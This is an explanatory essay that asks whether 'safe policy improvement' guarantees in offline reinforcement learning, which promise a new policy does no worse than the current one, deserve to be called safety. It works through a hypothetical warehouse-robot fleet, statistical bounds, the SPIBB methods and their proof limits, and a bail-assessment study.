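# Whether a guarantee of doing no worse than the current policy amounts to safety

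## What does a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee promise?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. It starts with a decision rule already in use, such as an insulin dosing schedule, an advertising system or a robot controller, and records of its performance. The task is to compute a better rule from the records alone, with a statistical guarantee that the new rule will not do much worse on average than the old one.

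Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, define a safe policy as one guaranteed to perform at least as well as a given baseline strategy. Their definition doesn't mention injury or damage. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that a well-known method with this kind of guarantee assumes the baseline is safe and puts no lower bound on the actual safety of the policies it returns.

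### Policies, rewards and returns

Most of the theory uses a model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the decision-maker picks an action. The decision-maker then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. For a warehouse robot, the state might include its position, its load and the positions of the other robots, and the actions might be the turns and speeds available to it.

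The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Theorists usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. Two runs of the same policy can have very different returns, because the environment is random and the policy may be too. Researchers therefore score a policy by its expected return. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines this as the average return over all the sequences of states and actions that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability.

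An invented fleet of warehouse robots receives a reward of +1 for each delivery and −50 for each recorded collision. Each run is one shift, and rewards are not discounted. Under the current policy, the fleet averages 100 deliveries and 0.2 recorded collisions a shift, so its expected return is 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 90. If every shift has exactly 100 deliveries and at most one recorded collision, four shifts in five return 100 and the fifth returns 50, so no shift returns 90. The robots also crush goods about 0.1 times a shift, but nobody logs this damage, so it does not enter the reward.

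### Learning without trying things out

Running a new policy to find out whether it is better can be dangerous in robotics or healthcare, as Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) note in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) add in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that when one policy runs on many devices at once, a bad update harms all of them. Offline reinforcement learning avoids such trials. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as learning from previously collected data without collecting more. The policy that produced the data is called the behavior policy. It is usually also the baseline policy, which is the policy now in use that a new one has to match.

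Logs have two weaknesses as evidence. They show the consequences only of what the old policy did, so if the robots never cut through the loading bay, the logs hold no information about what would happen if they did. The results in the logs also depend partly on luck. Suppose some shortcut would double the collision rate to 0.4 a shift, still with at most one collision in any shift. Five shifts on that shortcut would pass without a collision about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power). That is a small worry for one shortcut, but a learning algorithm compares thousands of possible policies and picks the one with the best record, which can be the best because of luck.

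Simple offline algorithms fit a model of the world to the data and return the policy that is optimal in that model. Simão and colleagues report earlier findings that, even on very small tasks, some combination of state and action is almost always missing from the data, and that these algorithms sometimes return policies that perform terribly in the real environment. The guarantee is meant to limit such failures.

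### The formula

In the form that Simão and colleagues give, with words in place of their symbols for the two returns, the guarantee is:

Pr( expected return of new policy ≥ expected return of baseline − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Both expected returns are those the policies would have in the true environment, which nobody knows exactly. The slack, ζ (zeta), is the loss of expected return that the guarantee still permits. The failure probability, δ (delta), is the permitted chance that misleading data cause the method to return a policy that loses more than ζ. If ζ = 2 and δ = 0.05 for the warehouse, the new policy's expected return is at least 88 for at least 95% of the datasets that the old fleet might have produced.

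If the slack ζ is two points of return, the new policy could make two fewer deliveries a shift or cause one extra collision every 25 shifts, and the formula treats these as the same loss. Because of the slack, as Galesloot and colleagues remark, a "safe policy improvement" method can satisfy the guarantee without achieving any improvement. Engelen and colleagues explain that, in some methods, users commonly fix δ and a minimum amount of data, then calculate the resulting ζ. The slack therefore isn't always chosen by considering how much loss the application could bear.

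### What the 95% refers to

"With probability 95%" refers to the random draw of the dataset, not to a 95% chance that the new policy will behave well tomorrow. Once the method has returned a policy, that policy has a definite expected return, say 91 or 86, which either clears 88 or doesn't. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) distinguish the chance that a given solution causes undesirable behavior from the chance that an algorithm, given random data, returns a solution with a high chance of causing it. The fleet's 0.2 collisions a shift belong with the first, as an average over shifts, while the 0.05 is of the second kind, a share of datasets.

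If a thousand warehouses were identical except for chance differences in their logs, and each applied the method once, at most about fifty should end up with a policy whose expected return is below 88. This is all that δ means, and it has some consequences that people tend to miss when they read "95% confidence".

Keeping the old policy counts as a success, so a method that always returned the baseline would satisfy the formula with ζ = 0 and δ = 0. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, allows for this by saying that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method will not change the current policy to a worse one. Suppose a cautious method changes the policy in only 100 of the thousand warehouses. All fifty permitted failures could fall among those 100. Half of the changes would then be for the worse, by more than the slack, and the guarantee would still hold. This is the worst case the formula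 allows, and real methods usually fail less often than it permits, but a manager who has just received a new policy cannot infer from δ = 0.05 alone that this policy is 95% likely to be fine.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the failures are. In the unlucky 5% of datasets, the new policy's expected return might be 87 or 20.

Researchers can measure the failure rate directly in a simulation, where they can draw many datasets and compute the true value of every policy. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Policy Learning with Abstention* for rules that decide who receives a treatment. They ran their method on more than 2,000 synthetic datasets with δ = 0.05 and counted how often it returned a policy worse than the baseline. The share stayed at or below 5%. Outside a simulation, researchers have only one dataset, so they can't measure this rate directly.

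### How a method earns the guarantee

Two main kinds of method offer this guarantee. One kind changes the old policy only where data are plentiful and copies it everywhere else. The other proposes a whole new policy, tests it on data not used to choose it, and keeps the old policy if the new one fails. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an influential method of the second kind, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits with introducing the statistical tools behind a later family of high-probability guarantees.

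The user supplies a set of logged runs, the action probabilities of the policies that produced them, a failure probability δ and a performance floor. The algorithm puts about one fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to choose one candidate policy and the test set to test that candidate once. Testing more policies on the same data could raise the chance that a bad one passes. If two bad policies each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%, and a realistic search covers far more than two policies.

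The algorithm chooses as its candidate the policy with the highest predicted return among those it predicts will pass the coming test. If it predicts that none will pass, it chooses the one it predicts will come closest.

The test then has to estimate the return of a policy that nobody has run. It uses importance sampling, which reweights old runs so that they stand in for new ones. Suppose that at one crossing the old policy takes the short aisle with probability 0.2 and the candidate would take it with probability 0.6. A logged run that took the short aisle counts three times, and a run that took the long way, whose probability would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, counts half. Averaged over many runs, the reweighted returns equal the candidate's expected return, as long as the old policy sometimes took every action the candidate might take. When a run has several decisions, their weights multiply.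 A run that took the short aisle at ten such crossings would have a weight of 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000, so one unusual run can dominate the average.

For that reason the average alone proves little, and the algorithm computes a lower bound on it, a figure that the true expected return will fall short of for at most a fraction δ of datasets. In the most cautious version the algorithm first rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and caps the reweighted returns at some value c, which tames the freak runs and can only make the estimate more pessimistic. With n test runs, and with m and s² for the mean and variance of the capped values, the bound is:

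m − √(2 s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Both subtracted terms shrink as n grows. If the bound reaches the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

The warehouse example shows how demanding this test is. The old policy's true expected return is 90, so it should pass a test with a floor of 88. Testing it requires no reweighting, and returns are rescaled so that 50 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 1. Even if the dataset's averages matched the true values, the bound would need about 1,130 test shifts to clear the floor, or a little over a year at three shifts a day. A candidate that behaves differently from the old policy would typically need more, because the weights add noise.

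Thomas and colleagues therefore also offer two less cautious bounds. One is Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed and would need only about 270 shifts in the same case. The other is the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average might vary. They call an algorithm with the cautious bound "safe" and one with either of the others "semi-safe", because the latter two rely on assumptions that are reasonable but strictly false. In 100,000 simulated trials on a skewed distribution, the cautious bound, set to a 5% error rate, made no errors, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%. The cautious bound needs much of its extra data because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

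The method behaved consistently with this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The cautious version never changed the policy with 50 logged runs, but it produced improvements with 900. A variant that kept candidates closer to the initial policy produced improvements with 400. With 5,000 runs, all three versions found an optimal policy. The researchers measured error rates below 0.6% on this problem, while the permitted rate was 5%.

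The user can set the floor to any number, whether or not it relates to the baseline. A warehouse manager dissatisfied with the current fleet could set it at 95, and the algorithm would return nothing until the data supported a policy that good. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the floor to an estimate of the initial policy's performance, so the test compares the new policy with the current one but inherits any error in the estimate. Sawarni and colleagues avoid that error by computing a lower bound on the difference between the two policies and accepting the new one only if the bound is above zero. The δ applies to a single use of the test. Over k uses, the bound on the chance of at least one failure grows to kδ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) made this correction to the original paper, which had given 2δ.

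### What has no place in the formula

A floor of 95 would still apply only to the average return, so single shifts could fall below it. A policy with 100 deliveries every shift, no collisions in 49 shifts out of 50 and ten collisions in the fiftieth has an expected return of 90. That is the same as the current fleet's, and the guarantee does not distinguish between them. The expected return also doesn't show how risk is divided among people. If the new routes moved most of the collisions from the loading bay to the packing line, the return could stay the same while the packers' risk went up.

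The crushed goods are missing for the simpler reason that they were never in the reward. The number crushed could rise from 0.1 to 1 per shift without changing the return, and logging more shifts would not make the test more likely to detect the increase.

Comparing a new policy with the baseline also doesn't set an absolute limit on risk. If the old fleet had made the same 100 deliveries but had a recorded collision on every shift, its expected return would have been 50. The guarantee would then have required a return of at least 48, and a new policy with one collision a shift would have met it.

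## Why would anyone call that safety?

Researchers who call this guarantee "safety" are mostly judging the decision to switch policies. Somebody already runs the old policy and will keep running it unless a better one turns up, so they consider a switch safe if it doesn't make things worse. "Safe" still seems a strange word for a guarantee that a fleet with a collision on every shift can meet. The four main arguments for using the word this way each need a premise that may not hold.

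### The old risks are there anyway

The original warehouse fleet averages 0.2 recorded collisions a shift, or about 219 a year at three shifts a day. Refusing to learn from the logs prevents none of them. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reason similarly about a scoring system that advises American judges on pretrial release. They think it natural to require that a new system perform at least as well as the existing one, because the existing one is already in use.

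An absolute limit can even lead to more collisions. Suppose the warehouse owner rejects any new policy with more than 0.1 collisions a shift. The owner would then reject a policy with 0.15 and keep the old fleet running at 0.2, which would cause about 55 more collisions a year than the new policy would. If deliveries stayed the same, a rule that only required the new policy to do no worse than the old fleet would accept it.

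Calling this guarantee safety assumes that the current policy is the only alternative. If the owner could also slow the robots down or stop them, doing no worse than the current policy would be a weak argument for a new one. It also matters who accepted the existing risks, because the owner chose the current policy but the robots collide with the packers.

### A comparison needs no threshold

Absolute limits are hard to set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) discusses methods that keep the expected return or its variance within a fixed limit. The first drawback it lists is having to choose the limit, since a bad choice makes the method too permissive or too restrictive.

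The arbitrary scale of rewards makes this harder. If the warehouse gave 10 points for a delivery and took away 500 for a collision, every policy would keep its rank, but the old fleet's return would be 900 instead of 90. Almost any policy would then meet a floor of 88, while the requirement to do at least as well as the current fleet would mean the same as before.

The slack makes the guarantee depend on the outcome's scale again, since a ζ of 2 would have to become 20 if the outcome's values were multiplied by ten. *SNPL* (2025), which presents a method for policies that must protect several outcomes, avoids this by stating each limit as a proportion of the baseline's value on that outcome. A user could allow a 2% fall in one outcome and no fall in another.

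The owner can compare policies without setting an absolute limit, but somebody still has to choose the right ratio between the reward for a delivery and the penalty for a collision. For example, a faster, rougher policy might make 110 deliveries and have 0.35 collisions a shift. With a penalty of 50 points a collision, it returns 92.5 and beats the old fleet's 90, but with a penalty of 100 points, it returns 75 and loses to the old fleet's 80.

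### Change bears the burden of proof

A no-worse-than-baseline method keeps the baseline policy by default and requires evidence before departing from it. Sawarni and colleagues count adopting a worse policy as a Type I error, which means rejecting a default hypothesis that is true. Their method can recommend treatment, recommend against it or abstain, and the baseline policy applies whenever the method abstains. The combined policy must then pass the test against the baseline.

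*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) applies the same idea to individual actions. As Galesloot and colleagues describe it, the user sets a minimum count, and in any given state the new policy may depart from the baseline only on actions that the logs record at least that many times in that state.

One reason to favor the default is that mistakes can take a long time to show. Laroche and colleagues point out that in crop management or clinical tests, people may have to wait several years to see the outcome of a treatment, and that a bad update could do irreversible damage in the meantime. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) adds that researchers often have one experimental sample and implement one resulting policy, which may be hard to reverse if it performs poorly.

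This argument holds only if mistaken changes do more harm than missed improvements, which is often but not always true. Ben-Michael and colleagues concede that their cautious criterion can miss changes that would bring large gains. For example, if patients keep ending up in hospital because of their insulin schedule, they stay on it while researchers collect enough data to replace it.

### The check comes before the exposure

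Petrik and colleagues observe that the manager of a product, a hospital or an investment usually won't allow an untested policy without some guarantee of how it will perform compared with the current one. Thomas and colleagues recommend requiring at least the initial policy's performance when the aim is to convince a user to let an algorithm tune that policy. The guarantee is partly a means of persuasion, but there is also a safety argument for it.

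Some methods learn by trial how likely a policy is to end in an error state. García and Fernández note that these methods have to reach such states repeatedly, for example by crashing helicopters or bankrupting companies, before they can estimate the risk and avoid it. A test on logged data causes no new crashes because it uses the ones that already happened under the old policy.

The guarantee works only if the logs are informative about what the new policy would do. Thomas and colleagues use "safe" to describe what people can believe about a policy given the data, so calling a policy safe is "not a statement about the policy itself".

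### Why not plan for the worst?

Petrik and colleagues rejected the usual method for finding a policy that does well even in the worst environment compatible with the data. They considered the method too conservative, though a cautious reader might want such a policy.

To show that a policy is safe in their sense, no worse than the baseline, they estimate a model of the environment from the logs and bound the error in its transition probabilities. The bounds are tighter for actions that the logs record more often. This leaves a set of possible environments, and the method assumes that the true one is among them. The standard test then compares the two policies' returns at opposite extremes:

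lowest return of new policy ≥ highest return of baseline

But the two sides of the comparison can refer to different environments. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two decisions. The effects of the first are known from the data, and the baseline's choice earns one point less than the new policy's. The second is worth either +10 or −10, nobody knows which, and both policies handle it the same way. The baseline therefore returns 10 or −10, while the new policy returns 11 or −9.

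The new policy is better than the old one by one point in either case. The standard test rejects it because the test compares the new policy's −9 with the old policy's +10. The old policy would also fail this test if compared with itself, because −10 is less than +10.

Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within each possible environment and look for the policy whose smallest advantage is largest:

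maximize, over policies, the minimum, over environments, of (return of new policy − return of baseline)

The baseline policy scores zero in every environment, so the best available score is never negative. If the true environment is in the set, the chosen policy's expected return can't be lower than the baseline's.

The solution is sometimes to choose at random. In another of their examples, one action gains a point over the baseline in the first possible environment and nothing in the second, and a different action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss gains half a point on average in either environment.

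The exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. Petrik and colleagues therefore use an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known exactly, because data often come from running the baseline. They tested it on a simulated website whose users differ in satisfaction and in how far they have progressed through the site. With few samples, the approximation did significantly better than the other methods.

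The paired comparison is clearly better than the standard test for choosing between two policies, because it removes the uncertainty they share, which shouldn't affect the choice. But a company that would go bankrupt at −9 can't tell from a guaranteed gain of one point whether it will survive.

### Absolute and relative safety

García and Fernández's survey is usually cited to show that the word "safety" is ambiguous. They write that safety has taken many forms in reinforcement learning and needn't concern physical harm. They define the field to include problems where it is important to ensure "reasonable system performance", respect safety constraints, or both. The criteria they review include high worst-case return, low variance and a low probability of reaching an error state.

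García and Fernández also review methods that set a minimum on the expected return, which they consider suitable when people already know a reasonably good policy and want to improve it without falling below some margin. One version allows a small chance of missing the minimum, and it is close to the formula for safe policy improvement if the minimum is the baseline's return minus the slack. Yet they warn that limits on the return or its variance don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term and don't suit most risky domains.

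*Safe Policy Learning from Observations* (Sarafian et al., 2018) cites the survey and distinguishes safety as an absolute measure, such as the worst-case criterion, from safety relative to a baseline policy. Its method uses the relative sense. It tries to learn, from observations of many non-experts, a policy that with high confidence does better than their average.

One reader interested in AI safety counted 34 uses of "safe" or "safety" in that paper and was still unclear what the word meant there or why it fitted. After looking at the survey, the reader took it to mean everyday safety in factories and streets, which aims to avoid injury and death. García and Fernández use the word more broadly than that, and Sarafian and colleagues guarantee something different. But the confusion is understandable, because few people would call beating the average amateur a safety property.

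Other papers define safety more plainly. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) requires the policy as a whole to perform at least as well as a baseline, and it contrasts this definition with work on avoiding states and actions that can cause catastrophic failures.

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) uses "safety" in the absolute sense. It studies programs that learn by imitating an expert, and it caps the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In one of its examples, even the expert's policy becomes unsafe if someone sets the cap at 20% after the learning is over. In the relative sense, with the expert as the baseline, the expert's policy would always be safe because it can't do worse than itself.

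### Bail and the status quo

The relative sense is also common in statistics and public policy. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) note that the exact meaning of safety varies in research on assigning treatments, and that in one line of work it means performing no worse than a "status quo" policy. Ben-Michael and colleagues' work on pre-trial release is an example. Jin and Egami's own guarantee instead limits the chance of harming an individual.

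Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a risk assessment used in Dane County, Wisconsin. One part adds up points for risk factors and flags anyone with four or more as at elevated risk of a new violent crime. A flag automatically triggers a recommendation of cash bail and maximum supervision. In a randomized trial of 1,891 cases, the judge saw the assessment in 948. The researchers asked whether the data supported a different threshold.

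The flag follows a fixed rule, so everyone with five points received one and no one with three points did. Importance sampling can't help, because there are no exceptions to reweight. The researchers instead assumed that the effect of a flag changes only gradually with the number of points. This let them bound the results of other thresholds, and they chose the threshold with the best worst-case result relative to the current rule. They call this safe because the method keeps the existing rule when a change could make things worse.

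The answer depended on how bad a violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag. If it is at most seven times as bad, the data supported raising the threshold from four to six, which would cut the number of people flagged by 95%. At higher ratios, the result depended more on how gradual the researchers assumed the change to be, and in some versions the threshold stayed at four. They declined to choose the ratio because they thought it depends on society's preferences.

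"Safe" has a limited meaning in this study too. The researchers set their confidence level at 80%, so they accepted up to a one-in-five chance that the data would mislead them about the effects of the current rule. They stress that the guarantee holds only if their assumptions about outcomes are correct. The guarantee also depends on the costs the policymaker sets, so it may not hold for people who weigh those costs differently.

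### An acceptable baseline and a complete return

All of these arguments assume that the old policy is acceptable. If the current bail rule detains many people for no good reason, the fact that it is already in force is a poor argument for using it as the standard, and putting the burden of proof on change protects the injustice. Checking a new rule from the logs would avoid experimenting on people, but they would still be subject to the old rule.

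The arguments also depend on the return capturing what matters. Petrik and colleagues explicitly assume that the true reward is known, and treat estimating it as a simple extension. That assumption fails in the warehouse because the reward leaves out the crushed goods.

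## How far can the promise be trusted on its own terms?

Even if the old policy is acceptable and the reward counts everything that matters, a method can return worse policies more often than δ allows, because the calculation of δ relies on assumptions about how the logs were produced that may be false. The proofs also tend to require enormous datasets, and one proof published in 2019 used an assumption that does not hold in general.

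### What the logs have to be like

The guarantee holds only if the environment stays the same between logging and deployment. Sawarni and colleagues give the example of deciding whom to vaccinate with the latest version of a vaccine when the only outcome data come from an older version. A test on those data might show with 95% confidence that a new rule beats the current one, but the result would apply to the old vaccine.

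They also work out how to plan for a limited change in outcomes. If outcomes can shift by at most α, giving a whole group the same treatment risks losing α per person, while tossing a coin between two treatments risks only half as much. Planning this way limits the damage from a shift, but it doesn't guarantee that the new rule will still beat the baseline afterwards.

The recorded state also has to include everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the warehouse robots' brakes heat up on every fast trip, and nobody records brake temperature. Fast trips cause 1 collision per 1,000 with cool brakes and 5 per 1,000 with hot ones. The old policy chose between fast and slow trips by coin toss, so half of its fast trips began with hot brakes, and the logs show 3 collisions per 1,000 fast trips. A new policy that always drives fast would nearly always have hot brakes and would cause about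 5. A method that fits a model to the recorded states would predict 3. Reweighting whole runs avoids this error, because the few runs in which the old policy drove fast throughout include the effect of hot brakes. But it gives those few runs very large weights.

Another problem arises when an unrecorded factor influences both the action and its outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls this an unmeasured confounder and explains that the logged relationship between actions and rewards then no longer reflects the action's effect.

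For example, suppose human supervisors send robots down a short aisle when it looks quiet, which is half the time, and the long way round when it looks busy. Nobody records how busy it is. The short aisle has 1 collision per 1,000 crossings when quiet and would have 9 when busy, while the long way has 3, so the current rate is 2 per 1,000. A policy of always taking the short aisle would raise the rate to 5, but appears to halve it because the logs show only 1 collision per 1,000 crossings there.

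More logs of the same kind would only increase the test's statistical confidence in the wrong answer. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes a similar point about machines with limited sensors, where adding good-quality logs doesn't help if key factors are missing from the data.

Methods that reweight the logs also need the old policy's probability of taking each action. Suppose someone changes the robots' settings without updating the records, so the recorded probability of taking the short aisle is still 0.1 when the true probability is 0.2. If a candidate policy would take that aisle with probability 0.6, each logged run down the aisle gets a weight of six instead of three. The candidate's estimated return could then be far too high.

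Galesloot and colleagues point out that when the old probabilities are unknown, researchers can estimate them from the data. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the resulting error by combining the estimated probabilities with a separate prediction of outcomes. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the probabilities and the prediction, so if each error is about 0.1, the bias is on the order of 0.01.

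How far the promise can be trusted depends heavily on who made the logged decisions. If a program made them all from recorded inputs, the probability of each choice is on file and no hidden factor influenced it. If doctors made them, someone has to estimate those probabilities, and the doctors probably also relied on things they didn't write down.

### Allowing for some hidden influence

Some methods allow for hidden factors. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them using the example of a doctor whose treatment choices depend partly on clinical intuition. The analyst sets a limit on how strongly hidden factors could affect the relationship between treatment and outcome. The method then returns a range of possible values for the new policy instead of a single estimate.

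In the warehouse, the analyst would have to decide how dangerous the short aisle might be when the supervisors avoided it. If it was at most k times as dangerous then as when they used it, always taking the short aisle would cause at most (1 + k)/2 collisions per 1,000 crossings. If k is 1, there is no hidden danger and the new policy halves the collision rate. If k is 3, the worst case is 2 per 1,000, the same as now. For any higher k, including the true ratio of 9 in this example, a cautious method keeps the old policy.

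The method therefore protects the warehouse only if the analyst chooses a high enough limit. The analyst can't work out that limit from the logs, because they contain no crossings of the short aisle at busy times. An analyst who sets a very high limit will avoid this mistake but also reject many good policies, because the ranges widen as the limit rises.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until someone has collected data that resolve the confounding. In the warehouse, just recording how busy the aisle is would help. It would then be clear from the logs that nobody had tried the short aisle at busy times, and a cautious method would keep the current policy at those times.

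### Why provable methods need so much data

Even if all the assumptions hold, the proofs can require more data than anyone has. The method of Laroche and colleagues, known as SPIBB, departs from the baseline only on actions with enough records in a given state. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, state the bound that determines how many are enough. Solved for the count N, it is:

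N = 32 V² L / (ζ² (1 − γ)²), where L = ln(2 × states × actions × 2^states / δ)

V is the largest size that an expected return can have, once the scale is shifted so that zero is in the middle. The count is high because the proof allows for several kinds of bad luck together:

- Errors in the estimated model shrink only with the square root of the number of records, so halving the slack ζ quadruples the count.
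- The errors at every future step might all favor the same wrong policy. With γ at 0.95, this makes the factor 1/(1 − γ)² equal to 400.
- The estimates have to be accurate for all actions in all states at once, and for every set of states that might come next. This is where L comes from.

Scholl and colleagues apply the bound to Wet Chicken, a small test problem in which a boat earns more the closer it floats to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The river is a grid of 25 states with five actions in each, V is about 20, and γ is 0.95. For a slack of 8 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 2.07 million records of an action in a state before the method may change how often it takes that action there. (They print 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95.) The old policy in their test took some actions on only 4% of its visits to a state, so collecting enough records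 of one such action would take about 52 million visits to that state.

Even with all this data, the guarantee would be weak. The old policy scores 29.5, so with a slack of 8 the new policy is only guaranteed to score at least 21.5, barely more than the 20.7 that a policy picking actions at random scores. Reducing the slack to 1 would raise the required count to about 132 million.

Engelen and colleagues quote a newer bound in which the number of states is no longer an exponent. If ζ is squared, as in the formula above, this bound lowers the 2.07 million to about 1.2 million. The earlier warehouse test needed only about 1,130 shifts because it evaluated one policy instead of every action in every state.

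### Setting the count by hand

Because of these numbers, people who use SPIBB usually pick the minimum count themselves. When Scholl and colleagues compared algorithms for performance, they used a minimum of 7 records for Wet Chicken and 10 for a set of random test environments. With a minimum of 7, the formula gives a slack of about 4,300. Returns in Wet Chicken range from 0 to 80, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee.

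In experiments by Engelen and colleagues, a minimum of 200 records gave a slack of about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task and 41 in rock-paper-scissors. Raising the minimum to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors reduced the slack to 19.

Small minimums seem to prevent disasters in practice. Scholl and colleagues ran each algorithm 10,000 times and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. By this measure, SPIBB and related algorithms did much better than simply optimizing a model fitted to the data, whose score on Wet Chicken was too low to appear on the chart. But the evidence comes from two simulated benchmarks, and the researchers had searched for the settings that performed best on each. A hospital with one dataset can't do that search because it can't check how the resulting policies would really perform.

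### What known structure saves

Engelen and colleagues use known facts about the environment to reduce the amount of data needed. If a robot's wheels are equally likely to slip at 40 crossings, for example, then 50 records from each crossing amount to 2,000 records of the same event. Their method pools such records when it estimates the probabilities and when it checks the minimum count. The user has to know that the probability of a slip is the same at every crossing, but not what that probability is.

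They also discard some actions before looking at any data. If an action's best possible result is worse than what the robot could guarantee by acting differently, no optimal policy will use that action, whatever the probabilities.

They tested both techniques on five simulated problems, with 1,024 repetitions for each. Pooling improved data efficiency by more than two orders of magnitude in a grid-world task and in rock-paper-scissors. Discarding actions improved it by up to two orders of magnitude in the taxi task and a version of Pac-Man. In the taxi task, the only problem where both techniques applied, combining them worked best.

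In three of the five problems, some repetitions produced a policy worse than the old one, and pooling made these losses larger. With pooling, misleading records about one crossing affect the estimates for all 40. Raising the minimum count reduced the losses in rock-paper-scissors and kept the savings. All the losses were within the permitted slack, but the slacks were so large that this isn't very reassuring.

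A hundredfold reduction is impressive, but it starts from a requirement in the millions. It also adds the assumption that the crossings are alike. If one has a polished floor, the pooled estimate will be wrong there.

### The Soft-SPIBB proof

SPIBB's minimum count is all or nothing: an action with one record too few can't change at all. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a gentler rule, called Soft-SPIBB. Each state gets an error budget, ε. Changing the probability of an action uses up some of the budget, and the same change costs more if the action has few records:

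sum over actions of (uncertainty of the action × change in its probability) ≤ ε

The method is described as provably safe under some assumptions. The one that matters here limits how uncertainty grows from one step to the next. If the robot follows the baseline, the average uncertainty at the next step is at most κ times the current uncertainty, for some κ below 1/γ. In the proof, each later step multiplies an error by at most κγ, which is less than one, so the total stays finite.

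Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in a very simple environment, where one starting state has one action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Suppose n is 4 and the logs contain 400 runs, with 100 reaching each end state. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it is twice as high in the end states as at the start. With γ at 0.95, the assumption allows it to be at most about 1.05 times as high. More data wouldn't help, because each end state would still have about a quarter as many records as the starting state.

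For any discount factor γ above about 0.71, two end states are enough to break the assumption. The researchers also checked the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, and for discount factors above 0.6 they found no combination of baseline and dataset for which the assumption held throughout. By then, Simão and colleagues and a doctoral thesis had repeated the claim that the method was provably safe.

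The repair adds the condition that, in every state, the new policy's mix of actions must look at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the average return that followed each action in the logs. Nadjahi and colleagues had a theorem with a similar condition, but their algorithms didn't generally satisfy it. They also judged the actions by a fitted model. Scholl and colleagues knew of no way to apply the proof's statistical inequality to such a model, so they used averages of actual returns instead.

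With this condition, the proof is fairly short. The difference between the two policies' returns is a sum over the states that the new policy visits. In each state, the estimated part of the difference can't be negative, because of the new condition. The estimation error can't exceed the budget ε times G, the largest possible size of a return. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy loses no more than:

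ε G / (1 − γ)

In Wet Chicken, G is 40, so a budget of 0.01 again gives a slack of 8. The proof requires the returns for each action to be independent. One long run doesn't naturally provide this, because two visits a few steps apart share most of their later rewards.

The repaired method stayed above its guaranteed score of 21.5 in all 10,000 runs, but it needed a lot of data to improve much on the old policy's 29.5. With 5,000 logged steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error bound that accounts for the variance of the returns. The best possible score is 43.1.

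The failed proof doesn't mean the original algorithm is dangerous. It did slightly better than the repaired version in the performance tests, and the best performer in the family was another variant with no proof.

### Measured failure rates

The best evidence that the promise can hold is a simulation by Sawarni and colleagues, in which their method stayed within the permitted 5% failure rate. Each simulated person had five characteristics, two of which determined whether the treatment helped. The method produced up to five candidates that abstained to different degrees and tested each at a stricter level to account for the repeated testing.

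With samples of 500 people or fewer, the abstaining method did worse than a simpler procedure, which picked the rule with the highest estimated value and put only that rule through the same kind of test. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method improved on the baseline more often and by more.

This result is encouraging, but the simulation satisfied every assumption by design. There were no hidden factors, the environment didn't change, and the researchers knew each person's probability of treatment. That probability was always between 0.1 and 0.9, so no one's outcome could get a weight above ten. The test also relies on a normal approximation, which tends to be more accurate when the weights are small.

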